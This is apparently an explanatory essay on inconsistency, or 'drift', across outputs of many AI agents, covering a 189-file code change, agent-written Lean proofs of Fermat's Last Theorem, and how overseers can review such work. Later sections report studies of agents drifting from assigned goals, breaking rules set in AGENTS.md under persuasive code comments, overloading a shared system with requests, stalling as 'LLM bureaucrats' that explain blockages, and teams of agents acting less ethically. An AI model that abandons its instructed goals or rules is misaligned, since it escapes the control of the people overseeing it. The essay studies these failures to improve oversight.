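Abenhaïm ended verification after two sessions in a row found nothing, without having set a stopping rule in advance. The sessions produced 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections. Refinement had already produced about 85 more, including estimates for five sessions whose records were lost.

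Nobody ran the program until verification was over. It then worked as specified, and Abenhaïm noticed no bugs in that first session or in about 30 later ones. The existing tests showed no regressions either. The change took three days and cost $2,430.

### How much two empty passes can show

The number of corrections fell unevenly. The fifth session found only two problems, but the next three found 28 in total. The fifteenth found ten, and then the count fell straight to zero. A low count can therefore mean that a session missed problems.

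Suppose each session has a probability d of finding a particular defect, independently of the others. The chance that two sessions both miss it is

(1 − d)².

This is 1% for an obvious defect with d = 0.9 and 81% for a subtle one with d = 0.1. Two empty sessions are therefore strong evidence that no obvious defects remain, but weak evidence about subtle ones. The true chance of a miss is probably higher, because every session used the same model, and defects of a kind that the model can't detect would survive any number of sessions.

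The successful use afterwards is similarly limited as evidence. If bugs appeared in 9.5% of sessions, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 independent sessions (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). Some of the bugs most likely to exist depend on timing, such as when a user closes a panel just as new text arrives, and these might appear in far fewer sessions.

The specification left out at least 29 of the 189 files that the final change touched, although the last refinement session had found nothing wrong. Refinement also checked only whether the specification fit the existing code. Whether it described what Abenhaïm wanted depended mostly on the initial discussion, because Abenhaïm only skimmed the specification, whose final version was 55 pages long. No program can check code against 55 pages of prose the way a proof checker can check a proof against its theorem statement.

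Besides the specification, the agent had standing instructions of about 250,000 characters, which contained hundreds of rules based on earlier failures. Another developer who copied the five phases without these rules might get worse results.

This is a single case with no comparison, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent. The source code is closed, so nobody else can repeat the work on the same code. Abenhaïm did publish the specification and more than 1,500 pages of session logs, and anyone can install the software to try the new behavior.

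### Behavior and structure

The projects differed in what the agents could check their work against:

| | C compiler | Bun port | 189-file change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference for behavior | test suites, GCC, real programs | old program and its tests | written specification |
| Reference for structure | brief description, convention | old code and porting guide | written specification |
| Reported problems | new features often broke old ones | 19 regressions, since fixed | none noticed in about 30 sessions |

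The last row doesn't show which method works best, because the new Bun runs on millions of people's computers, which gave its bugs far more chances to appear than those in Abenhaïm's software.

An existing program shows what the new one should do, but the developers still have to decide how much of the old structure to keep. Anthropic's guide describes a second port in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, chose a new structure, unlike Sumner. Krieger's agents turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript, and because the structure was new, their rules took the form of a design document. To check the new program's behavior, a script ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Krieger ran the whole migration three times, revised the rules after each attempt and kept only the last result.

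A controlled experiment shows what each kind of reference contributes. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, had models translate 300 small C programs into Rust. The models worked from the code, from a specification that another model call had derived from the code, or from both. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Code only | 98.6% |
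| Specification only, unchecked | 86% at best |
| Specification only, checked | 95.3% |
| Code and checked specification | 98.3% |

With only the code, the model tended to copy C's way of doing things. With only the specification, it used about a sixth as many unsafe blocks and triggered fewer than half as many style warnings, but it got the behavior wrong more often. With both, its output was nearly as correct as with the code alone, and the code quality was better. These programs were small and self-contained, so the experiment can't show whether a specification would keep a large project's modules consistent.

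To check a specification, Tadesse and colleagues had a model write a new C program from it and ran that program on the original's tests. If it failed, a model diagnosed the difference and revised the specification, up to three times. They later used the same tests to grade the Rust translations, so the score for checked specifications may be somewhat too high. The method also needs a working program to start from, which Abenhaïm didn't have.

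Anthropic's guide recommends that before a migration, developers run their tests on the original code, where they should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where they should fail. Abenhaïm could likewise have planted known deviations from the specification and counted how many each verification session found. That would give an estimate of d, though perhaps an optimistic one, because planted defects may be easier to find than those an agent introduces by accident.

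## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: one proof by dozens, then 1,000, agents

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its *kernel*, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics and that the proof establishes exactly the intended statement. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so it rejects a mismatched proof much as other languages reject text where a number is required. A library of Lean proofs is therefore the strictest case of mutual consistency. A theorem can use an earlier one only if both rely on the same definitions. If two agents define "graph" differently, Lean won't apply a theorem about one kind to the other until someone proves a link between them. The clinic's booking page, by contrast, ran even though it was built on a misunderstanding of the payments module.

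Lean also suits divided work. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets a project's architecture while people around the world fill in the holes. This resembles Brooks's division between a few architects and many implementers.

### The first run

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them.

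According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents wrote the other statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them, building on Mathlib and on files from two earlier projects. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities.

Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. DAPLab, Peng's lab at Columbia University, says they also duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built at Columbia. The successful run also used new software for managing the agents and built on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore overstates the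 platform's role by calling it the only variable.

### One lemma's path through Prove2Me

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the platform with a smaller result, the Sensitivity Conjecture. By this result, any set of more than half the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional hypercube must contain a corner with at least √n neighbors in the set. In an ordinary cube, for example, any five corners include one with at least two neighbors among the other four.

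The proof relies on a lemma about graphs. Let Δ be the largest number of neighbors that any vertex has. Let A be a symmetric matrix with entries of −1, 0 or 1, and with 0 wherever two vertices aren't neighbors. The lemma says that A's largest eigenvalue, λ, is at most Δ. To see why, take a vector v with Av = λv, and let vᵢ be its largest coordinate in absolute value. Row i of A has at most Δ nonzero entries, so

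|λ| |vᵢ| = |Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ| ≤ Δ |vᵢ|.

On Prove2Me, the lemma and its proof are separate objects:

1. An agent posts the lemma as a card, with a plain-language description and a Lean statement that has a placeholder instead of a proof. The platform accepts the card if it compiles, and nobody can edit it afterwards.
2. An agent submits a *proof-sketch* of the main theorem, which may import statements that nobody has proved yet. This one imports the lemma and two other main results. One gives a matrix for the hypercube in which half the eigenvalues are √n. The other implies that if the matrix is cut down to just over half the corners, its largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. By the lemma, Δ is then at least √n too.
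3. An agent submits a proof of the lemma in its own file. The platform checks that it proves exactly the statement on the card, without placeholders or new axioms.
4. Once every imported statement has a proof, the platform marks the main theorem as proved.

The cards and their links form a *directed acyclic graph*, in which arrows lead from each theorem to the ones it relies on and never form a loop. An agent with no memory of the project can use the graph to find which statements are still open, prove one without compiling the theorems that depend on it, and search the descriptions for results to reuse.

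Agents still have to state each lemma in a form that others can use. The agent that wrote this one stated it for any relation between vertices, rather than for Mathlib's standard graph type, so that it would apply directly to subsets of the hypercube. In the same project, an agent based a sketch on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected version completed that branch of the proof.

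People approve only a project's goal, definitions and main milestones. The milestones also give agents one official version of each important lemma, so they don't write incompatible ones. To help people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source it came from. Like the finder in Build-and-Find, this agent might report what such a statement usually means and overlook an unusual detail in the code.

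In the Fermat run, agents reviewed the statements. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Such a mistake can waste days of work, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because agents can't prove a false lemma in Lean.

### What the checks guarantee

When Prove2Me marks a card as proved, it has checked that card's proof against the statements it imports, but not the proof as a whole. If two theorems each relied on the other, for instance, both could pass separately and neither would be proved. Anthropic therefore ran further checks:

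| Check | What it established |
|---|---|
| Recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside the platform | Each proof matches its statement. |
| Building everything as one Lean project | The parts fit together, use only Lean's three standard axioms and imply Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem. |
| Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers | The final statement is identical to one in a reference file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. |
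| Nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel | A second program accepts every step. |

The comparator is needed because a valid proof can prove a different theorem from the one intended. In a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jireh Loreaux jokingly "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem by redefining powers so that xⁿ always equals 1, which makes the theorem true because 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The theorem's statement still looks right, and in a project with hundreds of files, the changed definition could be in any of them.

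Lean can also have bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof appear checked. Nanoda makes it much less likely that such a bug affected Anthropic's proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize the same theorem, also looked for tricks. The Next Web reports that he had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines, which only set up a convenient shortcut.

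These checks don't test whether the intermediate definitions are natural or general. This project didn't need them to be, because the intent was one sentence about whole numbers, and any definitions that led to a proof of it were acceptable. In a library for other people, the definitions and intermediate theorems are part of the intent, and Lean can't check whether they match it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

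### A finished proof that is hard to reuse

About two weeks after the run, Claude wrote an assessment of its own proof, which Anthropic published. The assessment lists several obstacles to reuse. The proof's main steps are named after famous theorems, but each covers only what the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem.

Much of the proof is also duplicated. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another file, as do about a fifth of all lines. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

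The separation that let agents work in parallel helps explain this. Besides the 29,511 theorems on cards, the files contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, each local to one file, so only about 5% of the results were in the shared graph. The search tool covered only the cards. An agent that needed a small lemma had no easy way to find out whether another agent had already proved it.

Unlike the clinic's four conventions, these copies can't cause a wrong result, because Lean checks each one. But the code takes a lot of work to maintain. When Anthropic updated Lean from version 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

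Buzzard compiled the proof and ran the comparator. The proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Buzzard reports in *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Buzzard writes that, mathematically, the work "tells us essentially nothing", because number theorists already trusted Wiles's argument. The work matters because it shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, which could make new research much easier to check.

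Buzzard also told Anthropic that such AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon", since this one has many layers. This is consistent with Claude's assessment, because the agents built layer on layer within the project, but other people would struggle to reuse the parts. Buzzard's own project therefore continues, adding general definitions to Mathlib and preparing a document that lets people explore a more modern proof.

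Even well-organized AI code would have to wait for review at Mathlib. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open proposals and doesn't accept reviews by AI, and that its human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of it is poor.

### The rerun with 1,000 agents

In November, Martin and colleagues had 1,000 agents prove the theorem again with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run. Their proof was just under two million lines, a seventh as long as the earlier one.

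General-purpose tools replaced Prove2Me. Git stored the Lean files and plans, and a grader checked each proof agents submitted to the shared version. The agents used a Postgres database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The database handles each change as a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all, so many agents can write to it at once without corrupting the records. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because in earlier tests a shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents.

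No human directed the team during the run, as Imperatrice (2026) emphasizes in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, but people had supplied much of the architecture in advance. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), all the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. The August agents had to write or adapt such definitions as they went, whereas all 1,000 agents in November started with the same ones. They therefore couldn't disagree about the most important parts of the design.

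The rerun therefore shows that agents can coordinate through a database and Git once they have shared definitions and milestones, but not that they could have done the first run that way.

Martin and colleagues write that agents need to coordinate both to avoid duplicating work and to build on one another's results. The shorter proof may contain fewer copies, but its length is weak evidence of this. Without any verbatim copies, the first proof would still have had more than ten million lines, so most of the difference in length must have other causes, such as a better model, the supplied lemmas or less boilerplate.

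### Two wrong definitions of one procedure

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 30,000 agents, writing definitions independently, formalized a 500-page combinatorics textbook in a week. The agents shared a Git repository and a folder of text files that listed open problems. Two reviewing agents checked each change, one for its mathematics and the other for its code quality. The project formalized all 340 target theorems and definitions in 130,000 lines of Lean.

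Agents working on different chapters defined the same type of partition three times. The versions were mathematically equivalent, but Lean treated them as different types. Moving the definition to a shared file temporarily created a fourth version. Two chapters then switched to the shared version. The third had 8,000 lines of code that relied on its own version, so an agent kept it and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

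The other, more serious case involved the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure that rearranges numbers in a table. The textbook takes five pages to define it and show that it works. Agents wrote two conflicting definitions, both wrong. One skipped the step that pairs off certain entries, and the other included it but then changed entries at the wrong end of a row.

Lean couldn't detect the error because a definition can be valid in Lean without matching the intended mathematics. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong procedure and recorded counterexamples to those that didn't, but they never traced the problem back to its source. Gloeckle and colleagues partly blame prompts that focused on finishing proofs, and reviewers that resisted changes to existing code. The agents assigned to look for project-wide problems had instructions too general to uncover this one, so the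 researchers paused the run several times and had other agents investigate in depth.

When stricter procedures required agents to document every obstacle, some became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained why they were blocked instead of solving the problem. With looser procedures, agents showed more initiative but produced more duplicate code and mismatched conventions. The researchers recommend allowing more freedom early in a project and tightening the rules toward the end.

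They also think a dependency graph would have saved work, because agents often attempted tasks that depended on unfinished ones. Prove2Me provides such a graph, and its milestones are meant to prevent competing versions of a lemma. Neither feature checks whether a definition is right, so someone still has to compare it with the textbook.

### The classification of finite simple groups

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger proof, which the company Axiom Math released in October. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a proof of 43.1 million lines.

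Like the November team, these agents started with a plan. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the blueprint they gave the agents, which maps statements from the source papers to milestones. The project also found a problem in the published argument it was using as a reference for one of the main steps, and had to take another route.

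Sources can also conflict. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, Han (2026) describes FormaTheoria, an earlier system that formalized four theorems on the way to the classification. The system's sources span decades and differ in notation, definitions and unstated assumptions, and it resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. It ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was still 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

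Axiom has since tried to produce a library that others can use. In November, it released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, 16 million lines of code based on a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. People and agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs, and every declaration links to a passage in the original text so that mathematicians can compare them. Johan de Jong started the reference in 2005 as a single connected work, so it was a more unified source than hundreds of separate papers. Axiom calls the result the largest reusable library of formalized mathematics, but other mathematicians have had only a month to try building on it.

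## Is drift across outputs a separate failure that oversight should look for?

People who oversee AI systems already look for wrong answers, ignored instructions and unsafe actions. They need to look for drift as well only if their existing checks would miss it. Drift counts as a separate failure if it meets four tests:

- Checks of single artifacts miss it.
- Scores that teams already collect, such as test results, don't predict it.
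- It has causes that other failures lack.
- Remedies for other failures don't remove it.

### Applying the tests

Checks of single artifacts miss a lot of drift. Meta's tutorial passed a check of 17 separate claims and still had four problems, and Lean accepted three incompatible definitions of the same type of partition. But when a file imports from a forbidden folder, a program can detect the violation from that file alone. Drift that makes outputs inconsistent with each other therefore meets this test, while drift from a written rule often doesn't.

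Whether an individual patch passes the tests barely predicts whether it respects the design. Across models, however, Wen and colleagues found a strong correlation between following rules and delivering working functions. The correlation is about 0.98 for the six models with published scores on both. These results are compatible because a stronger model does better at both tasks, even if its working patches follow the design no better than its broken ones. A team can therefore use test scores to help choose a model, but not to decide which of that model's outputs to review.

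Drift has at least one cause of its own, the division of work. Models contradicted themselves more when they wrote a story in separate stages than when they wrote it in one go. Agents also copy the code nearest to their task, so parts of a project that start out different tend to stay different. Other causes of drift, such as vague requests and forgotten instructions, also produce ordinary errors.

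Better prompts made the agents' code in SlopCodeBench cleaner at the start, but it still got worse. Elsewhere, it helped to give separate sessions something in common, such as a record of a story's facts, shared definitions in Lean or a checker with the project's rules built in. Drift therefore needs its own remedy, but the remedy doesn't have to be new, because software teams have used such tools for decades.

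Overall, the case for measuring drift separately is strong, and the case that it has a separate mechanism is weaker.

### Four ways to explain it away

Software engineers call shortcuts that make later changes harder *technical debt*. Human teams build it up too, and in 1975 Brooks described the loss of a unified design. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 human repositories before and after January 2024 and found that 59% were more eroded afterwards. The typical increase was 0.014, about half of what an agent adds in one checkpoint. Some of the increase may come from AI assistance and some from age, since code tends to erode even without AI.

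This objection is largely right about the structure of code, where agents produce a familiar problem faster. But unlike debt, some drift does harm immediately. The clinic's patient has an unpaid appointment today, and a false comment can mislead the first developer who reads it.

Agents may also drift because they lose track of instructions in long contexts. In MTAC-IFBench, compliance fell as conversations grew, though less for stronger models. This probably explains much of the drift from rules that a user states in conversation. It can't explain the drift in SlopCodeBench, where agents started every checkpoint in a fresh session, or the clashes in the clinic, which could have happened even if the agents had remembered every rule.

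Context length isn't the only thing that matters in long runs either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The agents' breakdowns weren't clearly connected to how full the context window was. The software around a model also matters. GLM-5.2 met all its constraints in 12.7% of turns in Claude Code, but in only 6.7% in OpenCode, another coding tool.

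The objection that drift is just incomplete specification is harder to answer. If artifacts all conform to the reference and still clash, the reference has a gap.

But filling the gaps isn't enough, because agents that had the relevant rules still broke them in about a third of cases in both SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate. Yu and colleagues also found a substantial set of constraints that every model they compared had violated, so switching between those models wouldn't have fixed the problem. And no one can list every necessary rule in advance. A team often learns that a rule is missing only by comparing two outputs and seeing that they handle the same thing differently.

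Finally, drift may fade as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. Erosion fell sharply between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, but rose slightly across three versions of Claude Opus. Progress was also uneven when Anthropic had teams of agents build a game together. Older models often left conflicting changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working in the same files.

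Larger projects could cancel out some of the improvement. If each artifact becomes ten times less likely to fail but each project contains ten times as many artifacts, the expected number of failures stays the same. Still, most of the models in these studies are no longer the best available, and the evidence can't rule out that drift will become rare.

### How harmless habits add up

A set can also fail because its parts are too similar. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that contacted the system up to 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

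Checking a queue often is reasonable for one agent, but it overwhelms the system when every agent does it. Agents that share a model and a situation tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The queue example comes from a single run that Anthropic chose to report, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

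The clinic's modules failed because their authors made different choices. The queue failed because every agent made the same choice, so a reviewer who measured only disagreement would have missed the problem.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about the safety of groups of agents: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues found experimentally that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Neither paper is about consistent design, but both support measuring a group's behavior directly.

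### Drift in an agent's goals

Researchers also use "drift" for a change in what an agent is trying to achieve. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in a stock-trading simulation. An agent managed investments for a fictional company, with instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then pushed it toward a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, but contained no instruction to switch. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

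The main score compares the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and any negative result counts as zero.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly.

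In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction explained little. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests agents imitate earlier behavior in their context, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. The test is too easy for newer models, so Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare them.

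*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) confirmed that newer models resist this pressure, with all of them showing almost no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments, though most models recovered in a simulated emergency room. How well a model generally obeyed its system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would resist. Qwen3-235B, for example, usually obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user message, yet it often inherited drift.

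Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran a similar test on coding agents. They put a rule in AGENTS.md and added code comments that gave reasons to break it over 12 tasks. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while the comments gave reasons to run a new check each time. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. It mostly followed the rule when the rule required the safer option and the comments favored speed. Forgetting can't explain this difference, which suggests that the model's preference for security played a part.

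Outputs can drift without a change of goal. All four of the clinic's agents could have been trying to do what the clinic wanted. Conversely, an agent that adopted the wrong goal at the start could produce consistent artifacts that serve the wrong purpose. An overseer has to follow an agent's decisions over time to detect goal drift, but can detect output drift by comparing the artifacts. Goal drift can also lead to output drift, because later agents may copy the work of an agent whose goal has changed.

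### Random inconsistency and systematic error

Errors across many outputs can be random or systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by having models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

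Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Longer attempts were more incoherent even when the task was the same, although their average scores were similar, so the rise wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones.

Averaging several independent answers reduces only the random part. With E answers, the formula becomes

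error = bias² + variance / E.

If bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.16, one answer has an expected error of 0.25. Averaging 16 answers reduces this to 0.09 + 0.16/16 = 0.10, and averaging more cannot bring it below 0.09. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers.

Voting has the same limit, because it strengthens whatever tendency the agent already has. Suppose an agent has two ways to report failures and picks the intended one 60% of the time. A majority vote among five independent attempts picks it 68% of the time. If the agent picks it only 40% of the time, the vote picks it 32% of the time.

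Voting is also impractical when an agent's actions are hard to undo. For a design choice, it is often simpler to decide once and record the decision. All the modules then match, although they will all be wrong if the decision was wrong.

The same distinction shows why comparing artifacts with each other isn't enough. Suppose each screen of an application should have a margin of width t, and X and Y are the margins on two independently generated screens. On average,

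(X − t)² = bias² + variance

(X − Y)² = 2 × variance

The second line leaves out the bias because both screens share it. If every margin is 10 pixels too wide, the screens match, and you can't find the error by comparing them. Hägele and colleagues studied repeated attempts at one task, but a project's artifacts come from different tasks, so their measurements don't show how much of the drift in real projects is random.

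### How to review a set

Together, these results suggest a review with four parts:

| Part | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks against a reference | broken rules, including mistakes that all artifacts share | anything the reference leaves out |
| Comparisons of sampled pairs | conflicting choices, even without a written rule | shared mistakes and rare exceptions |
| Trends over time | gradual decline | sudden failures hidden by an average |
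| A named owner of the intent | gaps and errors in the reference itself | problems that nobody reports |

Checks against the reference should run while agents are still working. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift builds up through actions that each seem plausible, so a check at the end may find it only after agents have wasted a lot of work. A late check may also find a bad convention only after later sessions have copied it.

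Checking random pairs of outputs catches common conflicts but often misses rare ones. If 20 of 100 modules report failures in one way and 80 in another, about 32% of pairs conflict, and ten random pairs have a 98% chance of including at least one conflict. If only one module differs, 2% of pairs conflict and the chance of finding one falls to 18%. Agents tend to copy nearby files, so reviewers should draw pairs from different sessions and different parts of the project.

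To measure a trend, a team has to apply the same rules consistently. It should record counts as well as rates, since a rate can fall just because the code grows, as it did in the study of Java projects. Averages can also hide serious failures. On Vending-Bench, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

When an artifact doesn't match the reference, the owner decides which should change. One person can't review every output of a large project, but could answer questions about the intent. Anthropic reported a rate of 30,000 changes a day for September. At that rate, one question per 1,000 changes would mean 30 questions a day.

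Wynter's checker roughly doubled or tripled the cost of each change. Wen and colleagues warn that a judge agent may need several rounds of tool use to check a rule, and suggest using smaller models or checking several rules at once to reduce the cost.

False alarms add to the work. When Wen and colleagues' judge agent checked whether agents had followed rules, it agreed with people about 92% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting violations was only 0.845. If its errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, it missed about 15% of violations and wrongly reported about 5% of the rules that agents had followed. In a project where agents break 20 of 1,000 rules, such a judge would find 17 violations and raise 49 false alarms. Checking just those 66 reports again would take much less work than repeating all 1,000 checks.

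Reviewers can also penalize differences that exist for good reason. In the clinic application, a declined card is a normal outcome, while a lost database connection is a fault, so it may be reasonable for the payments module to return a status for a declined card even if other modules raise exceptions. If reviewers reward only uniformity, an agent might rewrite working code just to make it match. The owner could instead require exceptions for faults and returned statuses for expected refusals. The payments module could then keep its status records for declined cards, and the booking page would have to check them before confirming an appointment.
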